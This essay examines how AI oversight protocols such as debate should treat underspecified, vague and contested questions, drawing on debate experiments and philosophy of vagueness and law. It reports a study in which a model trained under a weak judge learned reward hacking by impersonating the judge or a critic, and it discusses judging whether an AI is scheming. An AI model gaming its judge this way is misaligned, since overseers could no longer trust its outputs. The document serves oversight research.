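# How AI Oversight Protocols Should Handle Questions Without a Determinate Correct Answer

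## Debate, its judge and the assumption of one correct answer

Debate is the best known of the oversight protocols, which are fixed procedures for a judge to evaluate the work of an AI system that knows more or reasons better than the judge. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and the judge, a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. Researchers have tested it almost entirely on questions with one correct answer, such as what happened in a story or the solution to a maths problem. Many questions that people would like to ask a capable system have no such answer, because the wording leaves something out, a concept is vague, or people want different things. It is much less clear what a protocol should return for these questions.

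### Why the judge needs help

Developers train today's language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that rate highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters can't tell a true answer from a false one that sounds right, training rewards sounding right. In *Writeup*, an account of human debates that a team at OpenAI ran in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to paying a physicist by how good the answers look to a layperson, so that the physicist soon learns that care isn't rewarded.

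Irving and his co-authors order tasks by difficulty. The easiest are those a person can demonstrate. Next are tasks a person can't perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip. Harder still are tasks where the person can't judge the work because its flaws are too subtle to spot unaided. A second AI system could point out the flaws, but its criticism may itself be wrong and need criticising in turn, and so on. In debate, two systems continue this exchange, criticising each other's arguments until the remaining dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

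### How a debate runs

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both AI systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0.

The last step makes the game zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Strictly, the two rewards add up to one, but subtracting a half from each makes them add up to zero without changing which moves are best. A judge can also split the reward, in which case a verdict of 75 per cent for one side gives that debater 0.75 and the other 0.25.

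Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument rather than covering every consideration about beaches and temperatures. The hope is that strong opponents will steer it to the deciding consideration, much as an amateur can learn something about which of two strong Go players is better from one game between them.

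Debate was proposed as a training signal. Copies of one model debate each other many times and learn from who wins. After training, a user can ask the model a question and take its opening answer, with no opponent or judge. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes this from running the protocol during deployment to help a judge catch false statements as they come. The difference matters considerably for questions without a correct answer, because an unwarranted verdict during deployment misleads the judge about that question, while unwarranted verdicts in training shape how the model answers everyone afterwards.

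Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Michael and his co-authors designed consultancy as a worst case of learning from human feedback. A coin flip decides which of two answers the consultant must defend, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. This makes consultancy rather easy for debate to beat. According to Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, a win for debate here shows only that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Some later experiments therefore use open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

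### A lie needs a fact

Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a lying debater loses to an honest one, and the best policy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others, though a theorem about idealised judges gives some reason for hope.

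The claim assumes, however, that there is a lie to refute. A lie has to get some fact wrong, and refuting it means giving the judge a way to check that fact. If a question has two defensible answers and each debater says only true things in favour of one, the rewards must still be 1 and 0, or another split that adds up to 1. Both debaters are honest, so eloquence or the judge's prior leaning might decide the winner, and a model in training will still learn from the result.

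The question "How many primes are there between 0 and 10?" has one correct answer, which is four (2, 3, 5 and 7). A debater can still defend five by introducing ambiguity in its argument. It splits the range at 5 and claims three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If challenged on the lower half, it lists 2, 3 and 5. If challenged on the upper half, it lists 5 and 7. Each count is correct on some reading of "between", but together they count 5 twice, so the total is wrong.

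The question "Are viruses alive?" may have no single correct answer for a debate to find. Two biologists may agree about everything a virus does, including that it carries genes and evolves but can't reproduce without a host cell, and still answer differently, because the ordinary meaning of "alive" doesn't settle the case. Similarly, readers of a short story about a man named Joe and an injury to his son can agree on the whole sequence of events but disagree about whether Joe caused the injury. A debate on either question would still end with a winner.

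Irving and his co-authors saw part of this problem. They want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater can show that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise, a debater could win every debate by claiming not to know. In the holiday example, Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank with confidence, and Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. Irving and his co-authors also worry about rewarding admissions of ignorance too much or too little. If the winning argument is always that nobody can know anything for certain, debate is useless, but its designers would notice. The designers might not notice the opposite failure, where a debater should have admitted ignorance and the opponent couldn't win by pointing that out.

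Ignorance doesn't explain why the virus question is hard to answer, though. The paper's formal illustration is a board game that may be too long to play out in a debate of 100 moves. Alice claims that the game will take too long to resolve. She and Bob then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay, and Bob proves her wrong if he wins within the limit. Such a game has a definite result that a longer debate would reach, but a longer debate would not settle whether a virus is alive. Of the paper's examples, only the holiday question looks as if it may have no best answer, because its two attractions can't be compared.

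"AI safety via debate" says less about values. It grants that a reader may trust debate to tell a cat from a dog and still doubt it on complex moral questions, and it asks whether arguments can move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments". For future work, it proposes experiments on moral questions "where the judge is biased". Both phrases treat the difficulty as an error by the judge, which assumes there is a right answer to miss. Sometimes there surely is, but two unbiased judges may also weigh things differently, and rewarding the debater who corrects a bias doesn't help in that case.

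The original game also lets debaters choose what to argue for, and they may give the same answer. Most later experiments instead assigned the two sides opposite answers. This makes accuracy easier to measure, since one side is wrong by construction, but on open questions it removes the simplest way for debaters to show that they have nothing to dispute.

### What debate achieves when the answer is known

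When a question has a known correct answer, researchers can measure how often the judge picks it. Michael and colleagues recruited people, many of them from New York University's debate team, to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. Judges picked the right answer in 84 per cent of debates, compared with 74 per cent of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy.

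Their scoring rule for judges shows how deep the assumption of one correct answer runs. A judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The logarithm makes it pay, on average, to report one's real degree of belief. Certainty in the right answer scores 0 before the charge for extra rounds, a 50-50 report scores −1, and 10 per cent on the right answer scores about −3.3. It's a sensible rule for getting honest probabilities out of people. It is also impossible to compute for a question like the one about viruses, because there is no correct answer whose probability one could look up.

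Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the same research programme, says that a judge should stay at 50-50 when neither side has made a complete case, even if one side plainly argued better. He would accept many unresolved debates if the resolved ones reached the correct answer. That is better than demanding a winner every time, but 50-50 can mean either that the judge doesn't know which answer is correct or that both are acceptable, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone. Even on the story questions, after months of practice, judges confidently chose the wrong answer 6 or 7 per cent of the time.

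In the studies that followed in 2024, language models did the arguing. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges answered 88 per cent of similar story questions correctly after a debate, compared with 78 per cent with a consultant and 60 per cent with no help. The figures for model judges were 76, 54 and 48 per cent respectively. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, while making consultants more persuasive lowered it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate after a small model was trained to win debates, but that training consultants to persuade brought no such gain.

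A good part of these early gains may have come from showing the judge passages it couldn't otherwise see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (NeurIPS 2024), including mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge had the same material as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped on the tasks where a text was hidden from the judge, and results on the other tasks were mixed.

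The experiments of 2026 use much stronger models and are closer to the intended purpose. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested reward labelling, in which a weak judge decides whether a stronger model's solution deserves a reward. One model proposed a solution, a critic argued for or against it, and a weaker model labelled it correct or incorrect. The judge had full view of the material, which consisted of 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The labels were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. Compared with open consultancy, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairings of models and did not improve it for the other two. Where debate did not help, the critic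 was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's argument instead of checking it. Rebuttals after the critic's opening made no measurable difference.

That study labelled solutions but did not train a model on the labels. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did train one, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Reward hacking means that a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes instead of doing the task, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning with an AI model in place of the human rater. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics under a weaker, fixed judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned how to impress the judge, and by 30 per cent of the way through training about nine in ten of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. Accuracy peaked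 at 72.6 per cent and then fell. With a critic trained alongside the model, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed high. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The result depended on a word limit for the critic, because in earlier runs without one the critic won nearly every time by writing at length.

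The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was whatever the solver failed to get, so late in training it rarely conceded. One of its two main strategies was to pick at ambiguities in the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. This occasionally won it a few of the judge's votes, but seldom a majority. In mathematics, a reference answer limits the effect of such quibbles. On a question that has two readings, the same objection would be fair, but a critic with that reward has no reason to raise it only when it is fair. The team cautions that tasks with value judgments or ambiguous correctness may behave differently, since without an objective anchor the judge may find it harder to tell sound reasoning from reasoning that is merely plausible.

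### How questions get into the tests

Barnes and colleagues chose test questions that had "clearly one right answer" for someone who understands the problem. For several promising questions, they realised while working out the dishonest side of the argument that the question was underspecified and that there was a reasonable case for a different answer. They hoped to repair such questions by changing the set-up. They also told their judges that exactly one of the two debaters was trying to be helpful and make true claims, so a judge who believed this couldn't conclude that both sides had a point.

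The story questions in the experiments of 2023 and 2024 come from the QuALITY dataset (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), whose questions were systematically selected for having one clear answer. Hired writers read a text and wrote multiple-choice questions that were supposed to be hard but unambiguous. Three or five other people then read the whole text without a time limit, answered each question, and said whether a single option was the most correct, two or more were equally correct, or the question was unclear. The majority vote of these readers and the writer became the gold label, the single answer that the dataset records as correct. A question was kept only if one option won more than half the votes and most of the readers rated it answerable and unambiguous. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 passed and 883, nearly 12 per cent, were excluded.

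The pay also encouraged readers to agree with the majority. After the first round, a reader earned a 50-cent bonus for each question on which both their answer and their rating of ambiguity matched the majority's. A reader who thought two options equally good, but suspected that the others wouldn't, risked losing the bonus by saying so.

The debate researchers then filtered the questions again. Michael's team used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. Khan and colleagues required the readers to agree unanimously on the answer and that the question was unambiguous. Both teams also cut the four options to two, the gold label and the most tempting wrong answer. This filtering was reasonable, because researchers can't test whether a judge can be led to the correct answer without knowing what it is, and a disputed label would only add noise. The filter probably matters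 most for the difficult questions that debate is meant for. Individual readers rated 95.1 per cent of the easy questions in QuALITY as answerable and unambiguous, compared with 92.8 per cent of the hard ones.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the nine-task study also used, applies a similar test to experts. People with PhD-level training in a branch of biology, physics or chemistry wrote the questions. According to Bowman, the team verified that another specialist in the same field could answer them, and that scientists from other fields did badly even after searching the web for half an hour or more. Agreement between specialists is good evidence that a question has an answer, but requiring it makes a question that divides specialists a poor candidate for the set, however important the question is to the field.

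The 2026 experiments rely on program tests, hidden solutions and reference answers, which leave less room for opinion. But Elasky and colleagues found from debate transcripts on another programming benchmark that the tests did not always match the task description, so a program could satisfy a fair reading of the description and still be marked wrong.

So a figure like 88 per cent is the accuracy of judges on questions that several careful readers had already found to have one answer. It's real evidence that debate helps on such questions, but very little evidence about the questions the filters removed. Accuracy measures agreement with a gold label, so the problem goes beyond the usual worry about whether a result carries over to harder material. If one protocol returns a confident verdict on whether viruses are alive, and another reports that the answer depends on how one uses the word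 "alive", they will still get the same score if they do equally well on the questions that passed the filters. Experiments would need to include the open questions to tell the two protocols apart.

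## Unknown, underspecified, vague and contested questions

People may fail to agree on an answer because nobody has found it yet, because the question's wording leaves something out, because the case is a borderline case of a concept, or because they want different things. A protocol should return different outputs depending on the reason, so the four kinds of question need exact definitions.

- A question is determinate but unknown if, as asked, it has exactly one correct answer and nobody involved knows what it is.
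- A question is underspecified if its wording allows several readings with different answers.
- A question is vague if it turns on a concept with borderline cases and the case at hand is one of them.
- A question is contested if informed people who share a reading still disagree, typically because their values differ.

A question can have a determinate answer even if it uses a vague concept or has two readings. "Vehicle" has borderline cases, but a car isn't one of them, so the answer to "Is a car a vehicle?" is yes. "How many primes are there between 0 and 10?" may or may not include the endpoints, but the answer is four on either reading because neither 0 nor 10 is prime. The same question about 0 and 5 is underspecified, because the answer is three if 5 counts and two if it doesn't.

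### Four tests

A question is determinate but unknown if more evidence would settle it. Evidence here includes calculations, proofs and facts that nobody can now recover. In *No Right Answer?* (1978), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin points out that our uncertainty about whether Richard III murdered the princes gives us no reason to think the question has no answer.

It can take a while to find out that evidence won't settle a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry describes a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese. She calculates his body mass index, then consults a chart of weight for height, but each method leaves some cases undecided. Her son is a relative borderline case if her methods are inadequate but a better one could decide the matter. He is an absolute borderline case if the question itself leaves the matter open, so that no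 possible method could decide it.

When evidence can't settle a question, clarifying its wording might. The word "child" can mean someone's offspring or someone who is still immature, and a speaker can say which she meant without departing from ordinary usage. If that is enough to produce an answer, the question was underspecified. But ordinary usage has no sense of "child" that means anyone under eighteen, so she can't give the word that literal meaning just by intending it. She would have to stipulate a boundary, and a question that can be answered only this way is vague. According to the encyclopedia entry, stipulating a meaning changes the question. If someone cuts one head off a two-headed man, we can decide that "decapitate" means "remove a head" and conclude that he has been decapitated, but we will have answered a different question that sounds the same.

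The two cases also differ in how they should affect a speaker's confidence. Someone who asserts that all bachelors are men won't become less sure on learning that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal, but someone who calls a man tall should become less sure on learning that he is a borderline case. A judge could use this difference to identify which problem a debate has, by telling a debater about the other sense or the borderline status and seeing whether the claim needs to change.

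The last test, for contested questions, is whether people would still disagree if they had all the relevant information and interpreted the question the same way. People can also keep disagreeing about borderline cases of a vague term, so it helps to ask whether they would let someone else draw the line. Biologists can accept a textbook's definition of "alive" for the length of a course without losing anything, but people who disagree about whether a tax is just won't accept a definition of "just" that settles the question in one side's favor, because they disagree about where to draw that line.

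### The tests on four questions

"Are viruses alive?" fails the evidence test because biologists already agree about what viruses do, whereas anyone can find the number of primes between 0 and 10 by counting. Clarifying the question doesn't obviously help either, because the ordinary sense of "alive" doesn't settle whether viruses qualify. Stipulating a boundary would settle it, so the question is vague. Égré (2026) notes in *Vagueness* that vagueness concerns more than where to set a threshold on a single scale. People also have to choose which features count and how much weight to give each, and this is the difficulty with viruses.

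The story about Joe raises a question that is underspecified and, on one reading, also contested. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of it in its collection of questions without consensus. Joe is on his way to fetch his son from school when he stops to help an injured person. A neighbour waits 15 minutes for Joe, then drives the boy home, and a drunk driver hits the car. Did Joe cause his son's injury? If "cause" means that the injury wouldn't have happened without Joe's delay, the answer is yes. If it means that Joe bears some responsibility, readers have to weigh his good reason for being late against a parent's duty to turn up, and people who agree on that reading may still weigh these differently. Asking for clarification would be the right first step, but it might not settle the question.

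"Are there parallel universes?" comes from the same collection. It probably needs clarifying too, because "parallel universes" could mean regions of space too distant for their light to reach us, or the branches that some interpretations of quantum mechanics postulate. Once the asker has picked a hypothesis, such universes either exist or don't. Physicists may never get the evidence to tell, so the case looks like that of Richard III. A few philosophers would disagree. Dworkin mentions the view that there is no right answer to whether a man was brave if he died without ever facing danger, because nothing could count as evidence either way. Someone who applied that reasoning generally would have to say that there is also no right answer to whether an untestable hypothesis about other universes is true.

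### Whether vague questions have hidden answers

According to one theory of vagueness, vague questions are really unknown ones. The theory is a response to the sorites paradox. A one-day-old baby is a child. If someone is a child on one day, they are still a child on the next. It follows that someone who is 36,500 days old (about 100 years) is a child. The premise about the next day is the obvious one to reject, but in classical logic rejecting it means accepting that childhood has a last day.

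Epistemicists think that "child" has a sharp boundary and that nobody can know where it is. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of the view, explains our ignorance by a margin for error. On his account, we know that someone is a child at *n* days old only if we are right by more than luck, which requires that the person still be a child at *n* + 1 days. A correct guess about the last day of childhood has no such margin, so it isn't knowledge.

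Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, holds that epistemicists must give a reason to believe that sharp cut-offs exist and explain why we can't know them. The margin for error is an attempt to explain why we can't know them. The case for their existence rests largely on the drawbacks of giving up classical logic, and many philosophers find it incredible that words as rough as "red" or "old" could have such precise boundaries. Égré still describes epistemicism as controversial, because it assumes that there is always a fact about whether someone is tall.

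The main rival, supervaluationism, does not posit hidden boundaries. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) proposes that a vague sentence is true if and only if it is true on every way of making it completely precise. Suppose "alive" can be made precise in two admissible ways. Viruses are alive if the word means carrying genes and evolving, but not if it means reproducing without a host cell. "Viruses are alive" is then neither true nor false, but "Either viruses are alive or they are not" is still true because it holds both ways. This is awkward for a debate with two assigned sides, because the judge can be right that the two answers cover every possibility even though neither debater has a true answer to defend.

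This commits supervaluationists to some odd claims. Every sharpening of "child" gives childhood a last day, so they must accept "childhood has a last day" as true while also saying that no particular day is the last one. Critics question whether they mean this. Fine himself challenged the logical possibility of a borderline case in 2020, in work discussed in the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

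We can design an oversight protocol before philosophers settle this. On either theory, no argument from the debaters could let the judge know whether viruses are alive, so a confident yes or no is a mistake. The theories differ over how to describe the judge's position. An epistemicist can treat 50-50 as an ordinary report of ignorance. Stephen Schiffer, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, thinks that confidence about borderline cases isn't ordinary probability. Suppose Ned is borderline old and borderline bald. A judge who gives each claim a probability of 0.5, and treats them as independent, must give 0.25 to the claim that he is both. Schiffer thinks the judge should be just as confident that Ned is both as that he is old.

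Égré quotes a simpler diagnosis from the mathematician Émile Borel, who wrote in 1907 that questions about whether something is a heap are "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". This suggests screening out badly put questions before any debate begins. Screening would help, but it would sometimes be unclear whether a question is badly put. Many philosophers think that "borderline" itself has borderline cases.

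### Contested concepts

Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) contrasts "This picture is painted in oils" with "This picture is a work of art". Someone who disputes the first claim, perhaps because the paint looks like tempera, agrees with the speaker about what the words mean. People who argue over the second often disagree about what a work of art is. Pointing this out doesn't end the argument, because each side maintains that its own use is the proper one. Gallie thinks such disputes can be genuine. Although no argument can resolve them, they are "sustained by perfectly respectable arguments and evidence". His other examples include democracy and the Christian tradition.

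Gallie gives five conditions for an essentially contested concept. It must credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank their importance differently. What counts as the achievement must be able to change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict. Finally, each side must recognise that others contest its use of the concept, and must have some understanding of their criteria. "Alive" fails the first condition because being alive is not an achievement, and Gallie suspected that no purely naturalistic concept would meet the rest.

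To illustrate the conditions for an essentially contested concept, Gallie imagines a sport like skittles, without scores or official judges, in which each team has its own style, relying on speed, direction or swerve. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" and try to win over the uncommitted. At any time one team has the largest and loudest following, and everybody can acknowledge it as the effective champion without conceding that it plays best. Similarly, a debate verdict on a contested question seems to show only which side won over that particular judge.

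Gallie considers the objection that the teams are playing different games, fast bowling and straight bowling, and only imagine that they are competing. In the terms used here, the question of who the champions are would then be underspecified, and a clarification would end the quarrel. He replies that the teams are contesting one championship if they all took their styles from the same exemplar, an earlier team whose play everyone accepts as the way to play the game. He admits that this may sound specious until one applies it to real cases. On this test, whether a concept is contested or confused depends partly on its history, which a judge who reads only two short arguments may be unable to check. Gallie also grants that essentially contested concepts are liable to be ambiguous at first and are persistently vague, so questions about art or democracy can be expected to fall into several of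 these categories.

### Can both sides be right?

*Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel, 2004) gives a short proof that when two people disagree, at least one of them is at fault, though it can seem that neither side of a contested question has made a mistake. The paper defines a faultless disagreement as one in which A believes a proposition, B believes its negation, and neither is at fault. In its example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity thinks he isn't, and both know the paintings well and have thought about them.

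1. Suppose that Matisse is better. Then Felicity believes something untrue.
2. Suppose that he isn't. Then Olivia believes something untrue.
3. Believing something untrue is a mistake.
4. So one of them has made a mistake.

The proof uses little more than classical logic and the principle that "it is true that *p*" holds exactly when *p* does. Kölbel nevertheless wants to keep faultless disagreement and defends a form of relativism about truth. Wright, who has also defended the idea, says most theorists have come to reject it as incoherent.

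Supervaluationists hold that when a question is vague, as "Are viruses alive?" may be, neither "viruses are alive" nor its negation is true. If so, two biologists who insist on opposite answers both believe something untrue, and by the principle in step 3 both have made a mistake. This fits the Stanford encyclopedia's advice that people debating a borderline case should be agnostic.

Critics who accept the proof still have to explain why some disagreements seem faultless. Hu (2020) argues in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* that in at least some of these disagreements, one party believes something false even though both formed their beliefs as they should. Kölbel objects to views of this type, arguing that a method can hardly be flawless if it leads a fully informed person to a falsehood, and that such a person should have withheld judgment.

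Iacona argues in *Faultless or Disagreement* that an apparent dispute over taste is either faultless or a disagreement, never both. Two connoisseurs compare a €100 Barolo with a €100 Barbaresco. Each says "This is better" of a different wine, and they soon drop the subject. Either would accept "I like it better" as a paraphrase, so they aren't contradicting each other. Then a friend declares a €0.99 boxed wine as good as the Barolo. The connoisseurs argue that the Barolo is better, and this time they wouldn't accept the paraphrase, because they think the friend is wrong. Speakers can use "This is better" to report a preference or to make a claim about what any experienced drinker would find, and Iacona adds that they often haven't decided which they mean.

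Whether or not relativism is true, a judge can ask, before treating a question as contested, whether the person who posed it would be satisfied with an answer about someone's preferences, and whose. Some apparently contested questions will turn out to be underspecified. This test works less well for moral questions, because people who think a practice is wrong rarely accept "I dislike it" as a paraphrase. On Iacona's account, one side of such a dispute is then mistaken, and the question is determinate but unknown. A relativist would say that the question is contested and has no single correct answer. Which of them is right about morality is an open question, so when a protocol reports that a question is contested, this should mean only that informed people disagree, and leave open whether there is a correct answer.

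### Hard cases in law

Courts have to decide cases even when the law provides no answer, so legal philosophers have argued about this problem for decades. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart discusses a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart thinks interpretation can't always remove such doubts, because rules of interpretation also consist of general words. He calls this feature of rules open texture. Those who made the rule wanted a quiet park, but they never considered whether quiet matters more than children's enjoyment of toy cars, so the official who decides the case has to choose between these interests. The choice can be reasonable, but Hart denies that in such cases there is always "one uniquely correct answer to be found".

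The toy car example shows that a vague word can hide a contested question. Stipulating what "vehicle" means would make the word less vague, but any stipulation favours either the children or the people who want quiet. Hart also objects that fixing definitions ahead of time settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark".

Dworkin's example is a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and the community is divided over whether that makes it sacrilegious. Dworkin argues that there can still be a right answer even though "sacrilegious" is vague, because the court has to decide whether the contract is valid, and the law may contain principles for handling vague words. One such principle would treat a contract as sacrilegious only if it clearly is. A critic may reply that "clearly" is vague too. Dworkin has a technical answer, though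 he concedes that someone applying the principle could still be uncertain.

He also distinguishes vagueness from the simpler fault of omitting a possible answer. "Is Tom a young man or an old man?" may have no right answer because Tom is middle-aged. "Is Tom middle-aged or not?" covers every option but may still have no answer if Tom is a borderline case. Experiments that reduce a question to two options risk both problems, and adding an option fixes only the omission.

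The remaining argument is that lawyers disagree and neither side can prove its case. Dworkin compares legal reasoning to a game in which people debate facts about David Copperfield that Dickens never mentioned. Players can have good reasons to think that one claim fits the novel better than its opposite, even when they can't convince everyone. But nothing in the story bears on whether David had type A blood, so the players should say that this question has no right answer. Similarly, Dworkin holds that the right legal answer is the one that follows from the best justification of the settled law. He expects ties to be extremely rare in a modern legal system because there is so much settled law to fit.

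Dworkin's argument depends on there being a best justification of the settled law. Where two theories fit that law equally well, he prefers the morally better one, so moral questions must have right answers too. Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, confirms that the theory relies on there being right answers to most evaluative questions. Someone who doubts that there are such answers has little reason to accept that hard cases nearly always have one.

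An oversight protocol could treat a program as unsafe by default unless the debate shows it to be safe. This rule would produce a decision even where "safe" is vague, but the decision would be about what to do with the program. Recording it as a finding that the program is unsafe would be false determinacy, a definite verdict on a question that the evidence and the wording leave open.

### What disagreement does and doesn't show

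Cohnitz and Marques, in *Disagreements*, describe a common inference that if disagreements about a subject are faultless, there are no objective truths about it. Even if the inference is valid, one must first show that the disagreement is faultless, and the fact that people disagree doesn't show this. Most nineteenth-century physicists accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. They gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) recount in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. The question of whether the aether existed had a correct answer even while physicists disagreed about it, and for a long time most of them were wrong.

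Agreement can mislead in the other direction, by hiding that a question is underspecified. Everyone in Britain will say that the left is the correct side of the road to drive on, and French drivers are just as unanimous about the right. The British answer is correct about British law, but it doesn't show that the left is better. Hart remarks that it doesn't matter which side the rule prescribes, as long as there is a rule that people can identify. If a question leaves out the country, a panel drawn from one place may agree completely on one side.

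So disagreement is a reason to apply the tests, and agreement is not always a reason to skip them.

### Two working taxonomies

Radharapu and colleagues at Meta sort questions by the source of disagreement. They define no-consensus questions as those that have several valid answers and on which human annotators are likely to disagree. They collected examples in seven categories to test how language models behave as answerers, judges and debaters. The last column below applies the four tests to one example from each category.

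| Category | Source of disagreement | Example | What the tests suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Conflicting ethical frames | Should one patient undergo a procedure that will paralyse them but save four others from paralysis? | Contested, and underspecified if nobody knows whether the patient consents |
| Causal ambiguity | Interpretation of causes | Did Joe cause his son's injury? | Underspecified, and contested on one reading |
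| Linguistic inference | Several likely explanations | Which of two events best links the start and end of a short story about a rooster? | Underspecified, since the story omits what would decide it |
| Known unknowns | Partial scientific knowledge | Are there parallel universes? | Unknown, once someone picks a hypothesis |
| Subjective topics | Personal taste | Is live music more enjoyable than recorded music? | Underspecified until someone says enjoyable for whom |
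| Controversial questions | Social, ideological or political differences | Were Adam and Eve real historical figures? | Determinate |
| Cultural and social norms | Different practices | Should one give gifts with both hands or only the right? | Underspecified until someone names the country |

The categories help explain why people disagree, but they don't show whether a question has several correct answers. "Yes" and "no" can't both be correct about a particular hypothesis of parallel universes, however reasonable it is to be unsure. Adam and Eve either existed or didn't, although the question divides people along religious lines. A neutral answer to such a question may report the evidence accurately or avoid an unwelcome conclusion, and counting neutral answers doesn't distinguish the two. The controversial category also contains policy questions, such as whether protecting immigrants who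 arrived in the United States as children is good for the country, where people dispute both facts and values.

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, sort tasks by how easily people can check the results. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answers, as with a mathematical proof. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can't state precisely what makes something a picture of a bus, but they are good at recognising one. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

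Judgement can be flawed only where there is something to get wrong, so at least some of these tasks have right answers. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about estimating the probability that a new AI system is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers have to judge how much their tests reveal about the system's real aims, and how to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same errors. Experts could disagree about all of this, but the system is either scheming or not, apart from any borderline cases of the concept. A protocol should therefore give the best available estimate of the probability. If it only reported that experts differ, it would be treating an unknown answer as a matter of opinion, and the results could be disastrous. Whether the system is safe enough to release is a different question, because it also depends on how much risk people are willing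 to accept, which is contested.

Calling a task fuzzy therefore doesn't determine what a protocol should return. "Are viruses alive?" and "Is this system scheming?" may both lack clear criteria for a good answer, but more evidence would help answer only the second. The table below pairs each kind of question with the output that seems appropriate.

| Kind of question | Example | What would settle it | Output it seems to call for |
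|---|---|---|---|
| Determinate, and the judge can establish the answer | How many primes are there between 0 and 10? | Evidence or argument already to hand | A verdict |
| Determinate but unknown | Did Richard III murder the princes? | More evidence | A probability, or an abstention if the evidence is too thin to support one |
| Underspecified | How many primes are there between 0 and 5? | A clarified wording | A request for clarification, or one answer for each reading |
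| Vague | Are viruses alive? | Only a stipulated boundary | A report that the case is borderline, or a tie if the format allows nothing longer |
| Contested | Should one patient be paralysed to save four? | Neither evidence nor wording | A report of the positions and the values behind them |
| Under two heads | Did Joe cause his son's injury? | A clarified wording, for one reading only | A request for clarification, then whatever the chosen reading calls for |

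## What disagreement between annotators shows

A gold label is easiest to justify on the older view of disagreement, in which some annotators must be mistaken and the answers vary randomly around a true label. This view fits a question like how many primes there are between 0 and 10. If a question is underspecified, vague or contested, combining the answers still produces a gold label, often with high confidence.

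### Disagreement as noise

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gave this view the mathematical form that researchers still use. Dawid and Skene wanted to estimate from patient records how often each observer was wrong, without knowing the patients' true condition. Their model assumes that each item has exactly one true class, which nobody observes. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how likely that rater is to give each answer for each true class. A doctor who overlooks mild cases but never severe ones has a different matrix from a doctor who guesses.

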